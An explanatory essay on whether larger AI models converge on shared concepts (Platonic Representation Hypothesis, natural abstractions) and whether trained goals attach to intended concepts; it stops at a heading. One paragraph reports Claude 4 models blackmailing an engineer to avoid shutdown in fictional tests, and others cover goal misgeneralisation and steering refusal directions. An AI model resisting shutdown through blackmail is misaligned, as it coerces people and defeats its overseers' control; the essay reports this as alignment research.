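# Do larger AI models converge on shared, abstract concepts, and would their goals attach to the intended ones?

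## Representations, scale and what a trained goal is about

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The large language models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are neural networks. Developers first train such a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to behave in particular ways, such as answering questions, using software tools and refusing requests for help with crimes. Developers choose the examples and rewards, but they do not choose what the network learns from them and mostly cannot see it.

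Researchers comparing the internal representations of AI models have repeatedly found that larger and more capable models encode the same idea in more similar ways. This seems to hold across English and Chinese, across captions and photographs, and across models that different teams trained separately. The pattern matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a goal has to be about something. A model that has learned to "refuse harmful requests" might be responding to harm, or to something that merely accompanied harm in its training examples. If large models converge on broad, shared ideas, their goals might be about those ideas, and those might be the ideas the developers had in mind, but both possibilities are disputed.

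### What researchers can see inside a model

When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The model's *representation* of an input is the list, or vector, it computes for that input. For example, the sentence "the cat is asleep" becomes a point in a space of perhaps several thousand dimensions, usually close to the point for "the kitten is napping". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that these vectors hold rich information about a model's computations, but a person can't understand the raw numbers by reading them.

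A *feature* is a direction or unit inside a model that is active when a particular property is present in the input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on pictures of the bridge and on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. A feature is *language-independent* if it is active for the same meaning regardless of the language used to express it.

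Features are hard to find because models pack many of them into the same numbers, so that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues found theirs with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, it approximates the activation vector x as

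x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … ,

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active on this input. Training penalises the error of the approximation and also the total activity, which pushes most of the f(x) to zero. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues built had about 34 million entries, and on an average token (a word or piece of a word) fewer than 300 of them were active. The tool is lossy. The sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, not all of it, and roughly 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, the model may still have it.

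A *probe* is a cruder tool that needs fewer resources. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property, or the model's later layers may not use the information the probe found.

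Researchers test whether a direction matters by adding it to a model's activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A direction used to change behaviour this way is called a *steering vector*. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often make a steering vector by averaging the activations on one kind of input and subtracting the average on another. If the first kind is requests that a model refuses and the second is requests that it answers, the result is a *refusal direction*. Adding or removing it can strongly change how often the model refuses. Barez and colleagues warn that such a direction may be only one of the ways the model encodes refusal, or only part of one.

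*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand conversations in which an assistant declines to help with something dangerous. Developers use it to try to give the model many of the goals they care about.

### Why examples leave a goal open

Suppose that developers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, and that every example they use is in English. After training, the model refuses every harmful request in the dataset and answers every harmless one. It may have learned to refuse when certain English words turn up ("bomb", "poison", "kill"). It may have learned to refuse when an answer would do harm, in any language. Or it may have learned to refuse requests that sound illicit. If the dataset happens to contain no case on which these rules disagree, a perfect score on it is no evidence for one over another. New requests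 pull them apart:

| Request | Rule: these English words | Rule: harm in any language | Rule: sounds illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I build a bomb?", in English | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| The same question in Swahili | answer | refuse | refuse |
| "How do I kill a frozen program?" | refuse | answer | answer |
| A nurse asks which dose of a drug would kill a patient, so as to avoid it | refuse | answer | refuse |
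| A would-be poisoner asks in dry laboratory language | answer | refuse | answer |

Harm is the *intended concept*, the property that the training's designers meant the model to act on. "Sounds illicit" is an *abstract proxy*, a general concept that fits the training data as well as the intended one but differs from it elsewhere. It is no narrower than harm, and it also applies to requests in Swahili. A model that had learned this proxy would pass a test consisting only of translated training requests, so its developer might wrongly conclude that it had learned about harm.

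In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same ways of behaving are best for both under every condition that occurs in training. They prove that *goal misgeneralisation*, where a model competently pursues the wrong goal, can occur if the training method could return any model that does well in training and the environment is ambiguous between the developers' goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere. In their example, a model learns to say whether programs are correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It could end up predicting whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say, and these predictions differ on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

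The "may" in the theorem has no probability attached, and the theorem assumes a training method that favours none of the rules that fit. Real training favours some rules over others because some are easier for a given network to learn. For example, if a network already has a concept of harm, learning to use that concept may be easier than assembling a list of words. So the case for optimism about large models has to be that scale shifts training towards favouring the intended rule.

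Developers can also reduce the ambiguity by adding examples on which the candidate rules disagree, and they may not need many. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that game-playing agents learn the wrong goal when such examples are rare enough in training. It cites a 2022 experiment with a modified version of the video game CoinRun, in which a 2% share of such examples was enough to prevent this. But somebody has to think of the rival rule first. Swahili requests are easy to add, but it takes more imagination to come up with requests that are harmful without sounding harmful, and nobody can label bugs that the engineer cannot see.

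Something like this happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all their training against harmful behaviour consisted of ordinary chat, and in later tests that gave them tools and put them in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to the gap between chat and tool use. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also included the assistant's reasoning about its ethics and values, although its visible action, resisting the temptation, was the same in both datasets. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which the assistant only advises *users* about their own ethical dilemmas,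 worked as well on the test and better on a broader audit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns only the behaviour demonstrated in its training data.

### The argument in four steps

The hopeful argument about scale, spelled out, goes like this:

1. Larger models hold more abstract and more widely shared concepts.
2. Fine-tuning attaches behaviour to concepts that a model already has.
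3. So the goals of larger models attach to more abstract concepts.
4. Those concepts are the intended ones.

In the refusal example, the argument is that a large model leaves pretraining with a language-independent concept of harm. Fine-tuning in English connects refusal to that concept, so the model also refuses harmful requests in Swahili. This is also the concept the developers intended refusal to depend on.

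Some evidence suggests that models can be wired in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary findings, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of a set of two-choice questions. When the researchers put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1%. They traced the drop to features that detect harm interacting with a separate refusal feature, and suppressing that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. So detecting harm and acting on it were separate but connected processes in the model. The experiment shows the finished connection in one model, but not how training made it or how closely the "harm" features match what a person would call harm.

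Each of the four steps can fail while the others hold. For example, the claim that larger models have more widely shared concepts could fail because a large model might keep one concept of harm for English and another for Swahili. Fine-tuning would then still attach refusal to an existing concept, as in step 2, but only to the English one. "Larger" is also imprecise, because *scale* covers model size, training data and computation, and a trend that holds for one of these need not hold for the others.

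Fine-tuning also doesn't have to use the concepts a model already has. A model could memorise its examples, or form a shallow new rule that fits them, and leave its richer concepts unconnected to its behaviour. A negative result in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is compatible with this. Partway through a model's development, researchers trained it on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. The documents about bad behaviour affected results on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made no substantial difference.

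Step 3 doesn't quite follow from the two steps before it. A large model has narrow concepts as well as broad ones. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for popular tourist attractions in general. It also had a feature that was active on coding errors, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Fine-tuning could attach a behaviour to a concept at any of these levels. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports experiments that injected new facts into language models through continued pretraining and measured how far the models extended them along a taxonomy, as a person who learns something about robins might expect it of other birds. With the amount of data held fixed, the extension was strongest in small models (those with 70 million and 1 billion parameters) and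 relatively weak in larger ones, which is the opposite of the trend step 3 suggests. The proposed explanation is that larger models memorise the facts faster and so generalise from them more slowly. The experiments tested facts, not goals, so they don't refute step 3, but they do show that it needs evidence of its own.

The remaining claim is that the concept is the right one. The concept "sounds illicit" satisfies all of the first three steps, since a large model could represent it the same way in fifty languages and fine-tuning could attach refusal to it cleanly.

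### Three things "shared" can mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "shared" in step 1, which researchers use for three different findings.

A single model can use the same concept across languages or across text and images. When researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

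Different models can share representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared separately trained networks by scoring how far they agree on which inputs are alike. They call this agreement "representational alignment", which is unrelated to the alignment of an AI's goals. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the claim that models converge, in which they arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their representations converge. They judge the strong form less well supported.

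Models and people can also share representations. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks' representations resemble brain recordings, or in which networks agree with people about which images look alike.

None of these implies the others. Two models could agree closely on a concept that no person has, and one model could use a single concept of harm in every language but draw its boundary where people would not. Even agreement with people is not enough for step 4, because "sounds illicit" is an ordinary human concept but not the one the developers wanted.

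### Four views

People who accept much of the same evidence still disagree about trained goals. Huh and colleagues argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Others hold that many human concepts are *natural abstractions*, summaries of the world so useful that many different learners would arrive at them, and that a capable model's goals will therefore tend to attach to them. Critics of this view argue that an abstract goal can still be the wrong one, since an abstract proxy may fit the training data just as well as the intended concept. Still others expect capable models to form *superhuman concepts*, for which people have no word or idea, and a goal attached to one of those would be hard even to describe.

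## The view that models converge on one picture of the world

Huh and colleagues argue that networks with different designs, training tasks and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of the world, because the same world lies behind all their data. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows that things outside cast on the wall. In their version, the shadows are training data, such as photographs and sentences. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, said that language and vision models agree "because they're both shadows of the same world" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

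The most important comparison here is between models trained on different kinds of data. Two vision models trained on the same photographs might form similar representations only because both learned the quirks of that collection. A language model trained only on text and a vision model trained only on images have far fewer quirks in common, so any similarity between their representations more plausibly comes from the world itself.

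Huh and colleagues write about representations and draw no conclusions about goals. They come closest to discussing goals when they predict that larger models will produce fewer false statements and exaggerate the biases in their data less, as long as the data are complete and varied enough. Their hypothesis would support step 1 of the four-step argument, that larger models hold more widely shared concepts.

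### How to tell whether two models agree

Nobody can compare two models' vectors number by number. One model may use 768 numbers and another 4,096, and the tenth number need not mean the same thing in both. Huh and colleagues therefore compare each model's *kernel*, the table of how similar the model makes every pair of inputs:

K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

Here f(x) is the model's vector for input x, and the angle brackets mean the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), which is large when two long vectors point the same way. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers need paired inputs, such as photographs with captions. The vision model's table then has one row per photograph, and the same row in the language model's table is for that photograph's caption.

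The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours on which two models agree. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of input i's k nearest neighbours in models A and B, and there are n inputs, then

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

In a hypothetical example, both models represent five captioned photographs, of a snowfield, a wolf, a dog, a cat and a sofa, as two-dimensional vectors of length 1. Each vector is then just a direction, and an input's nearest neighbours are those at the smallest angles to it. The vision model places the five, in that order, at 0°, 20°, 35°, 60° and 90°, and the language model places them at 0°, 50°, 60°, 75° and 110°. With k = 2, the cat's neighbours in the vision model are the dog (25° away) and the sofa (30°). In the language model they are the dog (15°) and the wolf (25°), so the models agree on one neighbour out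 of two.

| Input | Nearest two, vision model | Nearest two, language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowfield | wolf, dog | wolf, dog | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, snowfield | dog, cat | ½ |
| Dog | wolf, cat | wolf, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, sofa | dog, wolf | ½ |
| Sofa | cat, dog | cat, dog | 1 |

The shares add up to 4, and dividing by the five inputs gives a score of 0.8. Random neighbours would already score 0.5 on average, because each input has only four candidates. The chance score is much lower in the real experiments, which use k = 10 and about a thousand inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 0.0098 for 1,024 inputs.

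The score is lenient because it depends on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far apart they are. The wolf is 20° from the snowfield in one model and 50° in the other, but the snowfield still counts fully as a shared neighbour. Huh and colleagues first tried a stricter measure, centred kernel alignment, which compares the whole tables, and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same medium. They argue that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates in a model may not matter. This is a reasonable defence, but they chose the lenient measure after the stricter one had shown little.

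### What the two experiments found

In the first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. They trained probes on each model's representations for 19 image-classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved, then measured how similarly the models in each group represented 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 dataset. The models that solved many tasks were much more similar to each other than those that solved few.

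This comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. Sixty-one of the 78 models were ResNets, an older design, and many of those were trained on synthetic images. The other 17 were vision transformers, a newer design, in sizes from "tiny" to "giant". Some of the agreement among strong models may come from shared designs and data.

The second experiment compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the researchers measured their skill by how well they predicted ordinary web text. More skilled language models had neighbours that matched those of the vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. Stronger vision models also matched language models better. Language models that matched DINOv2 more closely, a vision model trained on images without captions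 or labels, did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is about sixteen times chance, but the two models still agreed on fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest result, so the figure is a best case. They averaged the language model's vectors over all the words of a caption because they found no strong signal when they used only the last word.

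CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, was more similar to the language models than the purely visual models were. It became less similar to them after fine-tuning on image classification. Further training for a narrower task can therefore move a model away from the shared representation, which matters for an argument about fine-tuned goals.

Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four researchers who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis and co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected in Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's images and captions carry very similar information by design. Later papers that re-measured the convergence trend, including *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), dispute how much of it remains under better controls.

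### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards a common representation.

One reason models might converge is the number of tasks they must perform. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on ear shape, snout length or fur. If it must also judge breed, distance and whether the animal is asleep, most of those shortcuts stop working, and fewer representations are good enough for every task. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet involves a huge number of tasks, so it should narrow the options a great deal.

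Another possible reason for convergence is capacity. If a best representation exists, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may settle on different approximations. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to find the best one and so to resemble each other.

A larger network can also express more bad or needlessly complicated solutions that fit the same data, which by itself would make models less alike. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks to find simple fits even when training doesn't explicitly reward simplicity, grows stronger with size. The argument that extra capacity leads to convergence depends on this bias, because without a preference among equally good solutions, different models could settle on different ones.

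The experiments do not separate these causes, and a proof about a much simpler kind of network suggests a different one. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Inserting any invertible matrix after one layer and cancelling it in the next changes the representation in between but not the output. There are therefore infinitely many perfect solutions, and almost all of them have different internal representations, so doing the task well does not require two of these networks to have the same one.

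Ziyin and Chuang prove that training leads linear networks to representations that match up to rotation and scaling. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network in small steps on small random batches of data. This has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty for large gradients, and among all the perfect solutions, the penalty selects those with matching representations. The result holds for networks of different depths and widths, and once a network is wide enough to do the task, making it larger does not affect the match. The proof fails if the errors that remain after training depend on the input. If something similar happens in real networks, which are not linear, models may converge partly because everybody trains them in the same way, rather than because there is only one good way to represent the world.

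### Why two media could lead to the same kernel

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about what models are converging *to*. They offer it as one candidate, for an idealised world.

In this world, history is a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a text. Both do so one-to-one, meaning that an event always gives the same image and the same text, and no two events share either.

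The learner is *contrastive*. It receives pairs of observations and has to work out whether the two occurred close together or came from random moments. Suppose that terriers and sofas each make up 1% of observations, and that terrier-and-sofa makes up 0.4% of the pairs that occur close together. Among random pairs, the combination would make up only 1% × 1% = 0.01%. It is therefore 40 times as common among real pairs. The logarithm of this ratio is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two:

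PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

For the terrier and the sofa it is log 40, or about 3.7. It would be zero for two things that occur together as often as expected by chance, and negative for two that occur together less often than that.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given pair is real equal that ratio times a constant, which depends only on the mix of real and random pairs in training. The best possible learner must therefore give log odds of PMI(a, b) plus a constant c. If the learner computes its answer as the inner product of its two vectors, training pushes those vectors towards

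⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c.

The left side is the kernel, so a perfectly trained learner's kernel is a table of how much more often things occur together than they would by chance. Not every table can arise from inner products, but the paper proves that this one can if the world is smooth enough.

The last step brings in the second medium. Because observations are one-to-one, the terrier's image turns up exactly when the terrier does, and so does its text. Renaming events does not change how often they occur together, so the images, the texts and the events themselves all have the same PMI:

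⟨f_image(a), f_image(b)⟩ − c_image = PMI(a, b) = ⟨f_text(a), f_text(b)⟩ − c_text

So a learner that received only images and one that received only texts end up with the same kernel, apart from a constant.

The argument depends mainly on the one-to-one assumption. Suppose the writer uses the word "dog" for wolfhounds as well as terriers. Wolfhounds, like terriers, make up 1% of observations, but they are on sofas less often, so wolfhound-and-sofa makes up 0.1% of real pairs. For images, the PMI with "sofa" is 3.7 for terriers and log 10, or 2.3, for wolfhounds. In text, "dog" covers both breeds and makes up 2% of observations, and dog-and-sofa makes up 0.5% of real pairs, so the PMI is log 25, or 3.2. The text learner therefore has a single value that matches neither of the image learner's two. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the texts do not contain the difference between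 the breeds.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. For real data, they suggest a weaker version, in which the information shared by the two inputs and the models' capacity limit how similar the models can become. They tested this by having a language model shorten very long image descriptions to various lengths. Language models and vision models were more similar when the captions were longer, as the weaker version predicts.

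Koepke and colleagues repeated this with longer captions and found that the gain levels off at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models or two language models. Missing detail in captions explains some of the gap but apparently not all of it. When they replaced the one-to-one pairing with up to 12 generated images per caption or 11 generated captions per image, the score fell. This drop is weaker evidence against convergence than it may seem, because a dozen near-identical images for one caption crowd out the other neighbours. Koepke and colleagues themselves treat the drop as a limitation of the score.

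The experiments also test less than the derivation predicts, which is that two kernels match in full, because the score only compares lists of neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, ranked tests of agreement by strictness, and placed the hypothesis's claim at the strictest level and its main evidence near the least strict. They also proved, for a simplified model, that two learners with different contrastive objectives come to agree on the order of distances between inputs but not on the distances themselves. Most language models are trained to predict the next word instead of contrastively, and for these Huh and colleagues rely on other work suggesting that predictive training captures much the same statistics.

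The paper includes one check of the idea on real data, using colour. It counts which pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, calculates the PMI, and arranges the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with a higher PMI are closer together. It then arranges 20 colour words in the same way, using the distances between them in two language models. After rotation and scaling, the arrangements looked roughly alike, and also resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. This is a neat result, but colour is a favourable case because it has a few simple words that name something a camera records directly, which is not true of harm or honesty.

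### Where the authors expect the claim to fail

Some information exists in only one medium. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and ask how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". The second example is more worrying for goals, because most goals developers want a model to have are closer to freedom of speech than to an eclipse. Agreement between image and text models is weak evidence about concepts that images can barely express.

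"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also limits its claim to systems that do many things well. A program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts unrelated to a general picture of reality. The paper says robotics had not yet shown the same convergence, partly because slow, expensive hardware had left the field short of data.

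Finally, AI developers often aim for humanlike reasoning and favour designs that run well on the available chips. These shared habits could make models similar to each other, and to people, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This is a rival explanation for the main finding, and none of the experiments above rules it out.

### An extension to models that predict actions

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the hypothesis to *world models*, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. The researchers gave predictors of the same design different ready-made vision networks, which they kept frozen. Each predictor learned to forecast its own vision network's next output in five simulated tasks, including finding a way through a maze and moving a rope. The researchers compared the predictors' internal representations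 with those of a reference model, which they chose because it planned well.

Over ten rounds of training, the predictors that used two other vision transformers, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to the reference on most tasks. They did not simply inherit this similarity from their vision networks. After one round, similarity between the predictors was usually lower than similarity between their vision networks. By round ten it had often risen again, although the predictors had not generally become more like their own vision networks. Li and colleagues also joined parts of different predictors, with mixed success.

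The predictor that used a ResNet as its vision encoder never converged with the others. It planned poorly on most tasks, so this could be another case of weak models failing to converge. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the four predictors that used versions of DINOv2, and it still didn't converge with them, so competence alone was evidently not enough. Similarity sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed flat over up to 50 rounds of training. The study supports the idea that a shared task can make representations more similar, at least among similar designs, but it is not evidence that this effect keeps growing.

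### Similarity does not settle what a representation is about

Even if two models had identical kernels, it would still be unclear what their representations are *of*. Landau and Keren (2026) make this objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Some state in a person's brain becomes active when the person sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that its response to the horse is a mistake. But if a state means whatever it correlates with, this one means "dog, or horse in bad light", and its response to the horse is correct.

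A second brain with the same pattern of activity wouldn't help, because it would respond to the horse in the same way. The same problem arises with two models that refuse harmful requests. If both have a feature that is active for harmful requests and also for harmless ones that sound illicit, their kernels can match perfectly, and we still couldn't tell whether the feature detects harm imperfectly or detects illicit-sounding requests perfectly.

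Many philosophers answer Fodor by saying that a state is about whatever its function is to track, given how the rest of the system uses it. Older versions derive that function from evolution, which would exclude AI models. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from success and failure can also give a state its function. To find out what a model represents, researchers would then have to identify the internal states involved, trace which later parts of the model use them, and show how they contribute to the model's successes and failures. This requires experiments that intervene on the model's features, which similarity scores cannot replace.

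The objection is weaker against a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which models converge on shared statistics and this implies nothing about the ultimate nature of reality. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts convergence in roughly this sense. It argues that Platonism is optional because the mathematics involves only relations between inputs and its result is a statistic of the data.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also accept that models share a structure but deny that it must match the world's. The word "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons sit near pictures of serpents, even though dragons don't exist. Huh and colleagues have a partial reply, since they allow an "event" to be anything that indexes observations, even without physical meaning.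 But on that reading "reality" means only whatever produces the data, and people produce much of it.

Ramidi and Scharp think that people are the common cause. Texts, photographs and recordings all come from humans, who experience the world in certain patterns and pass these on in whatever they make. If they are right, models trained on such data should end up with concepts quite close to ours, including concepts of things that don't exist, such as dragons. This would arguably be more helpful than convergence on reality for anyone hoping to give a model human goals. The agreement would also depend on the data. A model that learned mainly from its own experiments, or from instruments that measure things nobody perceives, would have less reason to divide the world into the same concepts as people do.

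## The view that human concepts are natural ones, so goals will land on them

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, would expect even a model that learned mainly from instruments to end up with many of our concepts. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that concepts such as "tree" and "temperature" are useful to almost any learner. It is about particular concepts, whereas the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about a model's representations as a whole. Wentworth has used his hypothesis to estimate the chance that ordinary training would give an AI human goals.

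### Three claims in one hypothesis

The first claim is that the world allows short summaries of whatever matters at a distance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth gives the example of the water bottle next to him. It contains something like 10²³ particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. The exact positions of the particles have some effect on the other side of the room, but noise swamps it, so nobody there could use it to make predictions. Wentworth's telephone theorem makes the claim more precise for worlds in which things interact directly only with their neighbours, showing that information stays relevant over a long distance only if almost none of it is lost along the way.

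The second claim is that many kinds of learner arrive at the same summaries. Wentworth argues that they do because real learners have limited capacity. A program that simulated every molecule in a forest could predict the forest without any concept of a tree. A brain or a neural network can't pass that much information around, so it has to work with something smaller, and a summary of what matters at a distance is an obvious candidate.

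The third claim is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind ("most" is Wentworth's word, from a set of slides). He supports it with an argument about how babies learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and a learner with no preconceptions would need roughly that many labelled examples to learn which of them show an apple. A baby needs one or two, so babies must favour some concepts over others before they hear the word. But babies all have the same kind of brain, so their agreement on concepts is weaker evidence about what an AI would learn.

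The second claim is the hardest to make precise. When the interviewer asked Wentworth which learners he had in mind, he replied that his mathematics did not address this yet. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes that a wide variety of systems converge on the same abstractions. This disagreement seems hard to settle while "a wide variety" has no clear boundary, because a defender can always treat two systems that fail to converge as exceptions.

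### Natural latents and the biased coin

A *latent variable* is something that a learner does not observe but infers in order to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define which latents count as natural. Take two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, the parts tell you nothing more about each other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
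- *Redundancy*: you can recover Λ from either part alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, where H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once you know B.

With two parts, redundancy means you can still recover the latent when any one part is missing. With more parts, this is a weaker condition than recovering it from any single part. A bicycle's colour meets the stricter condition, since you can tell it from any small patch of the frame in a photograph. A loaded die's bias meets only the weaker one, since a single roll reveals very little about it, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give almost the same estimate as the full set. In the discussion of the earlier post *natural latents the math*, Wentworth explains that the stricter condition gives much better approximations.

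A biased coin illustrates the two conditions. Its probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips it 2,000 times. The first 1,000 flips (X₁) and the last 1,000 (X₂) are related, because if you saw 700 heads in the first half, you would expect about 700 in the second. But if you already knew that the probability of heads was 0.7, the first half wouldn't help you predict the second. The probability of heads therefore satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy approximately, because you can estimate it from either half, usually to within about three percentage points.

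Other summaries of the same flips fail at least one of the conditions:

| Summary | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's probability of heads | yes | approximately |
| Whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads | no | approximately |
| The complete record of the first 1,000 flips | yes | no |
| The exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips | no | no |

The exact number of heads gives an excellent estimate of the coin's bias, but it ties the two halves of the flips together when it should make them independent. If you know that there were 1,400 heads in total and 690 in the first half, you can work out that there were exactly 710 in the second. Wentworth fixes this by replacing the exact frequency with a random draw from the biases that are plausible given all the flips. The draw's small random error prevents you from working out the second half's exact count.

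Temperature is a more useful example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same temperature, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no information about those in another chunk far away.

### What the theorem guarantees about translation

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of Bob's latent, whichever one he uses, determines the value of hers. They prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

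The exact case has a short proof. When Bob's latent is held fixed at some value, the two halves are independent by mediation, so anything Alice calculates from the first half is independent of anything she calculates from the second. By redundancy, she can calculate her latent from either half and get the same answer. Her latent is therefore independent of itself, which is possible only if it can take just one value. So each value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

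For the other direction, suppose Bob's latent is the complete record of the first half. This trivially satisfies mediation, and so does the complete record of the second half. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whichever record Bob chooses, she must be able to recover it from each half alone, which is redundancy.

The guarantee also survives small errors. If Λ_A is Alice's latent and Λ_B is Bob's, then

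H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Here ε_med is the information, in bits, that the halves still share once you know Bob's latent, and ε_red is the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after you see only one half. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a more compact proof of the underlying result than Wentworth and Lorell's, which uses diagrams.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for the coin. Bob's latent is the probability of heads, and Alice's is whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. Alice's isn't a natural latent, but this direction of the theorem only needs it to be redundant. Mediation holds exactly, so ε_med is zero. Guessing the first half's majority from the second half leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bound is therefore about 0.12 bits, compared with one full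 bit of uncertainty if Alice knew nothing about the coin.

Suppose a person takes Alice's place and an AI takes Bob's. The AI's latents don't have to be natural to determine the person's concept, as long as they explain how the parts of the world are related and the person's concept is natural. The AI may hold much more information than the person, as Bob does when he stores every flip, and its latents can still be translated into the person's concept, which is the direction that matters for human goals.

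### From the theorem to the hypothesis

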